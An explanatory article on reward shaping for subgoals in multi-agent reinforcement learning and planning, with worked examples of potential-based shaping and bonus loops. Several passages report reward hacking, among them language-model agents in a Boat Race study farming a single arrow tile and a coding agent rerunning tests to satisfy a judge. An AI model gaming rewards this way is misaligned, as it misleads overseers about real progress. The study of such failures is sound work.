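# Reward shaping for subgoals in multi-agent planning

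## Joint tasks, sparse rewards and subgoals

Reward shaping is a technique for training and steering artificial agents on tasks where they rarely succeed. A designer attaches a numerical reward to the outcome that matters, and the agents look for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. If the outcome lies at the end of a long chain of steps, the agents may never reach it by chance. The designer therefore adds smaller rewards for subgoals, which are conditions on the state of the world that the agents meet on the way to the goal. If the goal is to deliver a machine part, for example, "the part is on the counter" is a subgoal.

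In multi-agent planning, several agents share the work of reaching the subgoals. The designer must decide which agent receives the reward for each subgoal and how large it should be, and a reward that helps one agent may hinder another. Extra reward can shorten training a great deal, but it can also change which behaviour receives the most reward. Further training may then make the agents better at behaviour the designer didn't want.

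### States, joint actions and values

In an example called the parts task, two robots, a supplier and an assembler, work at a shared counter. In state 0, the supplier holds a part and can put it on the counter, which leads to state 1. The supplier can then take the part back, which returns the task to state 0, or the assembler can mount it, which leads to state 2. From state 2, the assembler can deliver the finished product. Either robot can also wait. Delivery gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode (one full run of the task). No other step gives a reward.

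A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next. Here a single number is enough. At each time step every agent picks an action, and the combination, such as "supplier places, assembler waits", is a joint action. A policy gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent. *Leveraging Statistical Multi-Agent Online Planning with Emergent Value Function Approximation* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard model for such tasks, the multi-agent Markov decision process. This model consists of the agents, the states, the joint actions and two functions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for that step.

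Agents try to maximise the discounted return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, as in the parts task, a reward of 20 received two steps from now has a present value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2.

The value function V(s) of a joint policy is the return to expect from state s if the agents follow that policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect if they first take joint action a and follow the policy afterwards. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible play, which satisfy a recursive equation:

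V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

For the parts task, the equation can be solved backward from the end. In state 2, the best action is to deliver, which gives an immediate reward of 20. In state 1, the best action is to mount, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 20, so the value is 0.9 × 20 = 18. State 0 is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

| State | Best action and its value (V\*) | Value of other actions, with best play afterwards |
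|---|---|---|
| 0: supplier holds the part | place: 16.2 | both wait: 14.58 |
| 1: part on the counter | mount: 18 | both wait: 16.2; take back: 14.58 |
| 2: part mounted | deliver: 20 | both wait: 18 |

In states 0 and 1 every action earns an immediate reward of 0, so only the values distinguish mounting the part from taking it back.

### Partial observation and equilibrium

So far both robots have seen the whole state, but often they see only part of it. The usual model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a setting where the agents share one reward, but each receives only a local observation and must choose its actions based on its own history of observations and actions. In a typical case, from *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent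 reinforcement learning* (Devlin and Kudenko), two agents gather six flags spread over seven rooms. Each perceives only its own position and the flags it has picked up itself, so neither can tell directly which flags its partner has taken.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that limited sight does not matter if a task starts the same way every time and contains no chance events. The agents can follow a fixed timetable without looking at anything. In the parts task, the supplier places a part at step one, and the assembler mounts it at step two and delivers at step three. But if the part slips off the counter one time in ten, the assembler has to see the counter to know whether the part is there.

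A second complication is defining a solution. For a single agent, or a central controller that chooses every joint action, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Separate agents with separate rewards may have no joint policy that is best for all of them, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad. Suppose the two robots share the 20 for a delivery and both wait forever. The supplier gains nothing by putting down a part that the assembler will not mount, and the assembler gains nothing by standing ready for a part that never comes. Waiting is therefore an equilibrium from state 0, with a return of 0, and so is the productive routine, with a return of 16.2. Agents that each improve their own policy separately can get stuck in the waiting equilibrium.

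### Planning with a model, learning by trial

If the agents have a model of the task, they can plan. A model takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state and the reward, so a search can try out action sequences before any robot moves. Phan and colleagues distinguish global planning, which covers the whole state space, from local planning, which covers only the states within a fixed number of steps of the current one. The values in the table above came from global planning. This is impractical in large tasks, where agents commonly plan a few steps ahead, carry out one joint action, and plan again from the resulting state.

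Reinforcement learning needs no model. The agents act, see what happens, and correct their estimates. Devlin and Kudenko use a common rule called SARSA, after the five items it draws on (state, action, reward, next state, next action):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a fresh one, which combines the reward just received with the estimated value of what comes next. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one.

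Planners and learners both compare actions by a number. A planner adds up rewards along simulated sequences of actions, and a learner uses its estimates of Q. A number assigned to a subgoal can therefore influence either one, although it enters each calculation at a different place.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The task reward states what the designer wants. In the parts task it is 20 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, and it remains the measure of success whatever else the agents receive in training. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, keep the two apart in their formula for what agent i learns from:

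training reward of agent i = (task reward) / n + (shaping reward of agent i)

where n is the number of agents. They train on this sum, but they choose between competing reward designs by the task reward alone.

The shaping reward is an extra term used only to guide the learner. The SARSA rule adds it to r inside the bracket as F(s, s′), so the learner treats it like any other reward. It may be an event bonus, which is a fixed amount for completing a subgoal, or it may follow changes in a potential, a number that expresses how much progress each state represents.

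An evaluation function is a score that a search uses to compare states or actions, and nobody receives it as income. Searches need one because they usually stop before the task ends. The planner of Phan and colleagues looks h steps ahead and maximises

G + γʰ V̂(s at step h)

where G is the return collected within those h steps and V̂ is an estimate of everything that comes later. The estimate at the last state of the look-ahead is the leaf value. In state 0 of the parts task, a search that looks one step ahead without a leaf value finds a reward of 0 for placing the part and 0 for waiting, and has no reason to prefer either. With the true values at the leaves, placing scores 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 and waiting scores 0.9 × 16.2 = 14.58.

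The value function V\* is a property of the task and gives the return that best play would bring from each state. It is the ideal evaluation function, because a search with exact values at its leaves needs to look only one step ahead to find an optimal joint action. But computing V\* amounts to solving the task, so designers use an estimate instead, and subgoals are a natural basis for one. In an evaluation function, 18 would be the exact value for the state with the part on the counter. If the same 18 were given as a bonus each time the part was put down, it would reward the supplier for repeatedly putting the part down and taking it back.

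### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the experimental work on cooperating agents uses a simulated kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs on a small grid put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives both chefs a reward of 20. Each chef has six actions: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing. A team's score in the paper's experiments was the reward it collected in 400 steps.

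The original kitchen comes in five layouts. In Cramped Room, the chefs mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. Forced Coordination resembles the parts task, because a counter separates the chefs and neither can serve a soup alone. They have to pass ingredients and dishes across it. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave extra reward for placing an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and lifting a soup out with a dish. They reduced these bonuses linearly to zero over training. In the version that Urgun and Gungor use, the built-in bonuses are 3 for a placed ingredient, 3 for a useful dish and 5 for a cooked soup.

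The kitchen also allows a direct comparison of planning and learning. Carroll and colleagues used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to build a joint planner that found near-optimal plans over high-level actions such as "get an onion". Paired with itself, the planner scored higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the computation was feasible on only two of the five layouts.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout, each alongside a copy of itself. They averaged 259 points (about 13 soups) in Cramped Room, 199 (about 10) in Forced Coordination and 163 (about 8) in Counter Circuit, where the efficient strategy is to pass onions over a counter. Both chefs see the whole kitchen in this original version. *OvercookedV2* restricts their view, gives them different information and adds chance events. The learning methods tested there did badly when agents from separate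 training runs played together.

A different approach has since overcome that difficulty. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as programs and revise them after test games. These programs achieved the best scores between independently produced partners on all six of the new kitchen layouts they tested. In one layout where partners must settle on a convention during play, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points with such partners, against 23 for the best of the earlier learning methods. Agents that begin with random actions depend on shaping because they lack a language model's extensive prior training.

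### Why success is rarer in joint tasks

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. An agent that starts by acting at random must complete a successful sequence by chance before it has anything to learn from, and adding agents multiplies the number of possible sequences. One agent with 5 actions has 5³ = 125 possible sequences of length three. Two such agents have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions and 25³ = 15,625 joint sequences of the same length. Over ten steps, one agent has about 9.8 million possible sequences and two have about 95 trillion. In general, n agents with k actions each have k to the power nh joint sequences of length h.

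In the worst case, only one joint sequence of three steps leads to success, and two agents choosing at random will find it about once in 15,625 attempts. If each step depends on only one agent and the other can take any action, the odds return to 1 in 125. Most joint tasks fall between these cases. For example, the assembler can do anything while the supplier puts the part down, but the supplier has to leave the part alone while the assembler mounts it.

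Even after a first success, the reward spreads slowly to the estimates for earlier steps. Suppose all estimates of Q start at 0, the learning rate is 1 and every successful episode takes the shortest route. The first delivery then changes only the estimate for delivering in state 2, which rises to 20. The second success raises the estimate for mounting to 18, and only the third raises the estimate for placing to 16.2. Real learning rates are lower (Devlin and Kudenko use 0.1) and real tasks are longer, which slows this further. Their agents also keep eligibility traces, a record of recent states and actions that lets one reward update the estimates for many earlier steps at once. This spreads a reward faster, but it cannot help until the agents receive one.

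The agents also disturb each other's learning. Devlin and Kudenko describe two ways to set up the learners. Joint-action learners estimate a value for every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Individual learners estimate values only for their own actions and treat their partners as part of the environment. This keeps the tables small, but the environment then appears to change as the partners learn. While the assembler still mostly waits, putting the part on the counter looks useless to the supplier. Once the supplier stops doing it, the assembler has no parts to practise with.

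Urgun and Gungor measured how much sparse reward can hurt learning by training teams on the task reward alone. They used Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, an Overcooked layout where each chef has a separate kitchen and the two share the pots. In each layout, the average final score over five runs of 409,600 time steps each was 0.0. Teams trained the same way did much better in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which two agents had 50 steps to collect three pieces of food and could lift each piece only together. They scored 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the results varied widely between runs. Needing a partner evidently does not prevent learning by itself. Making a soup takes many more steps than collecting a piece of food, and the team receives no reward until a chef serves it.

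## Paying a fixed bonus for each subgoal

The simplest way to reward progress is to give an event bonus b for each completed subgoal. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) traces the idea to animal training, where a trainer feeds an animal for approaching a lever instead of waiting for it to press the lever by accident. Laud explains the benefit in terms of the "reward horizon", the delay between taking an action and knowing its true value. In the parts task, a bonus for putting the part on the counter gives the supplier feedback immediately instead of two steps later.

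Fixed subgoal bonuses can speed up learning considerably. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained single agents in a grid maze where they had to collect keys and unlock doors to reach an exit worth 10. When each key and each door earned an extra 2, 90 of 100 separately trained agents reached the exit after 40 episodes of practice, compared with 3 of 100 without the bonuses. With the bonuses, value estimates have to spread backward only across the longest gap between one subgoal and the next, rather than along the whole route. In a small example in the paper, this cuts the number of updates from 8 to 3.

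### When looping beats finishing

Suppose the two robots receive b every time the supplier puts the part on the counter, on top of the 20 for a delivery. They can place the part, mount it and deliver, which earns

b + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 20 = b + 16.2

Or the supplier can place the part, take it back, place it again and continue like this forever. The bonus then arrives at every second step:

b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = b / 0.19

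Looping yields a higher return than finishing when b / 0.19 is greater than b + 16.2, or when the bonus b exceeds 3.8. With b = 3, looping yields 15.8 and finishing yields 19.2. With b = 5, looping yields 26.3 and finishing yields only 21.2, so the best joint policy never delivers anything.

A single round of the loop gives the same threshold. In state 1, taking the part back and placing it again delays the delivery by two steps, which lowers its value from 18 to 14.58, a loss of 3.42. The extra bonus comes one step later and is worth 0.9b, which exceeds the loss when b is above 3.8. A time limit on the episode therefore doesn't remove the problem. With b = 5, the robots do best to loop until they have just enough time left to deliver.

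For a delivery reward B and a loop of two steps, looping becomes optimal when the bonus exceeds B(1 − γ²). This threshold falls quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With B = 20 and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.40. Designers like high discount factors for long tasks because a distant goal then keeps more of its value, but a high discount factor also reduces how much an agent loses by postponing the goal for another bonus.

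Whether the agents can undo the subgoal also matters. A bonus for mounting can't create a loop in the parts task, because the robots can't remove a mounted part. If placing and mounting both earn b, the loop threshold rises to about 4.8, because the robots collect more by finishing.

A bonus below the threshold can still cause trouble during training. The threshold determines which behaviour is best, but the agents don't know which one that is at the start. With b = 3, robots that have never made a delivery have only seen reward from placing the part. As far as they can tell, looping earns 15.8, while placing the part and waiting earns 3. The more they loop, the less often the assembler can try mounting the part.

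Zhai and colleagues also tested a reward that an agent can collect repeatedly. In a version of the game *Pac-Man*, the agent won by eating all the food before a ghost caught it. With a one-time bonus of 1 for each piece of food, it won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. When it also received 1 for every step it survived, it won 12.9%. It concentrated on dodging the ghost and left the food uneaten.

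### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

The best-known case of looping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent controlled a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. It first had to learn to balance, and its only signal at this stage was a punishment for falling over. It needed about 500 falls on average, according to Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). Then it had to ride to a goal. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance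 under reward transformations*. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions where each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this long enough will collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

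The soccer case is closer to a subgoal bonus. A robot is meant to score goals, but goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) says the robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. The lecture gives no measurements, so the case is better evidence of how the mistake arises than of how common it is.

Language model agents can also collect subgoal rewards repeatedly without making progress. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests them in Boat Race, a small grid world. The designer wants full laps, but the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, stepped on and off a single arrow tile. Two smaller Qwen models learned to do the same through reinforcement learning. They collected a visible reward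 of about 22, while their score for actual laps, which they never saw, ended near 0. A much larger Qwen model completed proper laps without training and collected a visible reward of 24. Because the two behaviors earned nearly the same visible reward, further training on it could do little to correct the agents.

### Paying only once

The obvious fix is to give each bonus at most once per episode. Endless placing then earns b in total, while finishing earns b + 16.2, so finishing is better for any b.

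But if the bonus is paid only once, the state must also record whether it has been paid. Suppose the supplier has placed the part, collected the bonus and taken the part back. The robots are in state 0 again, but placing the part is now worth 16.2 instead of b + 16.2. The equation for V\* assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the joint action and the next state, and here it also depends on the past. A SARSA learner with a single estimate for placing the part in state 0 would keep revising it up and down, because the same action sometimes earns the bonus and sometimes doesn't.

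The designer can restore the assumption by adding a flag to the state that records whether the robots have already received the bonus. State 0 splits into "0, unpaid" and "0, paid", and each version has its own values. With m such bonuses, there are up to 2^m combinations of flags, though the order of the subgoals usually rules many of them out. If the agents see only part of the state, they must also observe or remember the flag. For example, the supplier may know that it has received the bonus while the assembler does not.

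### Detours

If the supplier can also hand the part straight to the assembler, who mounts it in the same step, the robots have a shortcut from state 0 to state 2. Delivery follows in the second step, for a return of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The route over the counter takes three steps and has a return of 16.2, so without shaping the robots should use the shortcut.

A one-time bonus of b for putting the part on the counter raises the value of the slower route to b + 16.2. If b exceeds 1.8, the slower route becomes optimal.

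| Bonus b | Shortcut | Counter route, then deliver | Endless placing, if every placement earns b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 18 | 21.2 | 26.3 |

With b = 3, looping is never the best choice, even if the bonus is repeatable, but the robots still take the wrong route. The example also shows why the flag matters, because the best route depends on whether the robots have already received the bonus. Before they have received it, they should use the counter. If the supplier ends up with the part again after they have received it, they should use the shortcut, because using the counter no longer earns a bonus.

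In longer tasks, a much smaller bonus is enough to justify a delay. If the shortest route takes 30 steps, a delivery reward of 20 has a present value of 0.94. One more step of delay reduces that by about 0.09, so a bonus of 0.1 in the first step would justify it.

Zhai and colleagues found that one-time bonuses leave the shortest route optimal if every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order. The original parts task meets this condition, but adding the shortcut violates it. They tested a case that doesn't meet the condition in a maze called 4-Door, which has three routes to the exit. Each key and each door earned a one-time bonus of 2, so routes with more locks earned more. When reaching the exit earned 10, trained agents settled on a 24-step route and collected 12 in bonuses. When it earned 1,000, they took about 12 steps, the length of the shortest route. All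 the agents reached the exit in both cases, so the success rate alone would not have shown the detour.

Raising the task reward did not remove the detour immediately. After 350 episodes, the agents that received 1,000 for reaching the exit still needed almost 21 steps on average, and they came close to 12 steps only after about 1,550 episodes. The bonuses quickly led them to a working route, but finding the best one took much more practice.

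### Caps on bonuses

Besides awarding each bonus only once, a designer can cap the total from all bonuses. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, did this for a simulated soccer team of eleven players, whose programs they developed by repeated selection and variation. They scored each team on a list of achievements and scaled the scores so that each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined, which meant that no amount of contact with the ball could make up for a missed goal. Getting near the ball counted for less than a thousandth of a point, kicking it for less than a hundredth, each goal for a full point, and winning the match for more. Once a team had learned to score, the smaller items had almost no influence.

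Keeping the bonus tiny suits a process that compares whole matches, because even a thousandth of a point can decide which of two goalless teams survives. Such a small reward may barely affect an agent that learns from single steps. Zhai and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which only the repeatable rewards have to be small. Their example is the training of agents for the team game *Dota 2*, where winning earned 5 and destroying a tower, possible only once per tower, earned between 2.25 and 4.5. Gaining experience, which happens throughout the game, earned 0.002. Small repeatable rewards reduce the incentive to loop, but the tower rewards are large enough to cause detours.

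### Taking the bonus back after a success

In *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), agents follow instructions in a grid world, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", and receive a bonus for completing simpler instructions on the way, such as "go to the red ball". Each simpler instruction can earn its bonus only once per episode. If the agent completes the whole task, the method subtracts all the bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting, from the final reward. A bonus of λ at step t leads to a deduction of λ / γ^(N − t) at the final step N.

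In the parts task with b = 5, the robots receive 5 for placing the part at step 1. When they deliver at step 3, the deduction is 5 / 0.81 = 6.17, which leaves 13.83 of the delivery reward. The return is 5 + 0.81 × 13.83 = 16.2, the same as without the bonus. The shortcut is still worth 18, so the deduction makes it optimal again, which the cap alone could not do.

The robots keep their bonuses when an episode fails. Mirchandani and colleagues could have deducted those bonuses too without changing the best policy, but every failed episode would then have a return of zero, and the agent would lose much of the guidance the bonuses were meant to provide. Because a failed episode can now have a positive return, the bonuses have to be small. Suppose the robots place the part at step 1 but aren't ready to deliver until step 15. By then the deduction has grown to 5 / 0.9¹⁴ = 21.9, which is more than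 the 20 they would receive for the delivery, so they do better not to deliver at all.

To rule this out, Mirchandani and colleagues require

λ < γᴴ r / m

where H is the time limit, r the reward for succeeding at the last moment and m the number of simple instructions that can earn a bonus. This can be very strict. One of their tasks has a limit of 128 steps, 36 simple instructions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 2 for a last-moment success, on a scale where an immediate success would earn 20. The bound works out at about 0.015. A designer who knows that a good agent finishes much sooner, or that only a few of the instructions can apply, may use a larger bonus, and Mirchandani and colleagues found that this can speed up learning. The guarantee then depends on the designer being right.

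It also depends on detecting the subgoals correctly. *ELLA* uses a trained classifier to decide when the agent has completed a simple instruction. The classifier worked as well with 2,000 training examples as with 15,000, but with 100 it was right only 66% of the time and the agents failed to learn properly. In a team, the deduction also has to fall on the agent that received the bonus. If the supplier keeps the 5 and the assembler takes the deduction, the team's total is correct but both robots have the wrong incentives.

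*OpenReward* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains a language model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, and it gives the bonus for using tools only if the final judgement is correct. The model searched far too much without this condition, and too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgement. The condition removes the incentive to collect bonuses in episodes that fail, but it gives no help before the first success. It also doesn't remove detours. In the parts task, with a bonus of 5 that depends on delivery, the counter route is still worth 21.2 and the shortcut 18.

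Another option is to use only penalties. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether a coding agent has repeatedly tried to fix a problem, and the agent could satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore subtracts 1 for steps that match a list of suspicious patterns, such as consecutive repetition, and adds nothing for avoiding them. An agent can't increase its reward by triggering a penalty, but the list covers only the tricks that the designers thought of.

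In the parts task, it is easy to see that taking the part back is the step to penalise. If the supplier loses b each time it does this, placing the part and taking it back forever earns b − 0.9b + 0.81b − …, which comes to 0.53b. Placing the part once and leaving it there earns b, so the supplier has no reason to loop. The detour remains, because robots that use the counter and then deliver the part never incur the penalty.

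## Paying for changes in a potential

Penalties can stop a loop but not a detour. A potential prevents both with a single rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) for how much progress it represents. When the task moves from s to s′, the agents receive the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this reward leaves a task's optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses. They also attributed well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the core mathematics to work by Porteus from 1975.

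### The parts task with a potential

Let the potential be 0 while the supplier holds the part, 10 when the part is on the counter, 15 when it is mounted and 0 after delivery. The table shows the robots' reward for each step, including the 20 for a delivery, and the action values with and without shaping.

| State and joint action | Reward with shaping | Q\* without shaping | Q\* with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
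| 0: place | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 0: both wait | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 14.58 | 14.58 |
| 1: mount | 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5 | 18 | 8 |
| 1: both wait | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| 1: take back | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 14.58 | 4.58 |
| 2: deliver | 20 + 0.9 × 0 − 15 = 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2: both wait | 0.9 × 15 − 15 = −1.5 | 18 | 3 |

Placing the part and taking it back earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, however often the robots repeat it. Placing the part and then waiting forever also earns 0, because the robots gain 9 and then lose 1 at every step. The full path earns 9 + 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 16.2, the same as without shaping. The direct handover from supplier to assembler earns 13.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 18, so it is still the better route.

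The supplier gets its feedback as early as it would with an event bonus of 9. A repeatable bonus of 9 would be far above 3.8, the threshold at which looping becomes optimal.

### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of N steps,

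return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the task ends, the middle term disappears. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed bounds. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agents start, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank.

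The same argument works from any later state, which gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value with shaping. In state 1, for example, all three action values in the table fall by 10, and mounting still beats taking the part back by 3.42. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

Klassen's proof for the optimal values uses the recursive equation. It subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right:

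Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the optimality equation of the shaped task, and Q\* − Φ is its solution. The proof covers chance events because it averages over the possible next states. It also covers a central controller that chooses joint actions for both robots. If the robots learn separately, we need to ask instead whether shaping preserves the Nash equilibria.

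Individual steps around a loop can still earn a reward under the theorem, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The supplier, for example, receives 9 each time it places the part. Later losses cancel this gain only if they are counted, so how an episode ends matters a great deal.

### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but no potential can produce it, then adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment. Their abstract qualifies this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it adds no guidance.

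A reward of another form can therefore be harmless in a particular task. For example, a repeatable bonus of 3 for placing the part does no harm in the original parts task, but it causes a detour once the shortcut is available. Unlike a designer who uses a potential, a designer who uses the bonus has to know that no shortcut exists.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive change to the reward even if the designer has certain kinds of information about how actions change the state.

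### A potential for flags collected in order

The theorem allows any potential, but some are more useful than others. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating V\*. They first did this in an undiscounted grid world where each step gave a reward of −1. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated V\* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempted move brings the agent roughly 0.8 squares closer. They also tested a potential half that size.

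They then added four numbered flags that the agent had to pick up in order before going to the goal. The state recorded how many flags the agent already had, and the potential was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

Here n is the number of flags collected, and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps from the start to the goal. The 5 is the number of stages in the task, one for each flag and one for the goal. Subtracting 0.5 treats the agent as halfway through its current stage. The fraction is the share of the task that remains, and the minus sign is there because each remaining step gives a reward of −1.

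If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises to −28, −20, −12 and −4 as the agent collects the flags. Since γ is 1, the agent receives 8 for each flag and 4 for reaching the goal, where the potential is 0. Moving between flags earns no shaping reward. The shaping reward totals 36 for every policy that finishes, so policies differ only in the number of steps they take. In this task, the potential works just like a set of one-time bonuses, because the agent must collect every flag and can't put one back.

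Ng, Harada and Russell compared this potential with a more finely tuned estimate and with no shaping. They concluded that potentials based on distance and subgoals can reduce learning time substantially. The formula requires only a count of completed subgoals and a guess at the length of the task, but it assumes that all stages take about the same time.

### The discount factor and the endings

The γ in the shaping reward must equal the agents' discount factor. If a programmer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the potential of the mounted part is 25, then delivering earns 20 − 25 = −5 and waiting earns 0, so the robots do best to keep the finished product forever. With the correct formula, each step of waiting earns −2.5, for a discounted total of −25 over an endless wait. Delivering still earns −5, which is 20 more than waiting forever, the same difference as without shaping. *Reward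 Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) confirms that a reward without the matching γ is safe only if the designer fits it to the task's transition probabilities.

The potential also has to be zero at every ending, including failures. Suppose the assembler can press a "give up" button once the part is on the counter, which ends the episode without a delivery. If this ending keeps a potential of P, placing the part and giving up takes two steps and earns

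9 + 0.9 × (0.9P − 10) = 0.81P

Delivery earns 16.2, so giving up earns more when P exceeds 20. With P = 25, for example, giving up earns 20.25. With P = 0, it correctly earns nothing. The mistake is easy to make because a program that computes the potential from the positions of objects does not automatically return zero when the episode stops.

In an example from Grześ, one ending has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the total and can cause the same problem. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated.

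Time limits also count as endings, so if one stops an episode while the part is on the counter, the last step must use a potential of 0 for that state, even though its potential is 10 in the middle of an episode. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead also stops early, but it can keep the potential of its last state as a useful leaf value.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve a potential as the agents gather experience. The sum still telescopes if each state has the same potential when the agents leave it as it had when they arrived. Bahrpeyma writes the rule as

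F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where k counts the time steps. Suppose the robots place the part, and the potential of state 1 rises from 10 to 12 while they wait for one step. They receive 9 for placing, 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 0.8 for waiting, 0.9 × 15 − 12 = 1.5 for mounting and 5 for delivering. The discounted total is 14.58, which is exactly the value of a delivery one step late.

This pairing is easy to break in systems that store past steps and learn from them again. If the program updates the potential of the next state but keeps the old one for the current state, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the newest potential restores the correct form at that moment. But the learner faces a slightly different task after each update to the potential, and the theorem doesn't show that its estimates will converge.

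*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training, relying on the result for changing potentials. For finite episodes, it gives zero potential at the end of each episode as the only requirement. Bahrpeyma's analysis suggests that this is not enough when the potential changes, because the timing of the updates also matters.

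### The same effect from different starting values

A fixed potential is closely related to a learner's initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives both the task reward and the shaping reward, and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every update.

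For example, suppose the first learner starts with all its estimates at 0 and the learning rate is 1. When the robots mount the part, its estimate for mounting rises from 0 to 3.5, the reward with shaping. The second learner starts with estimates of 10 in state 1 and 15 in state 2. It receives no reward for mounting, but its estimate rises from 10 to 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, also an increase of 3.5. In each state s, the second learner's estimate for every action remains Φ(s) higher than the first's. Both learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. Most common methods meet this condition, including the method of usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally trying a random one.

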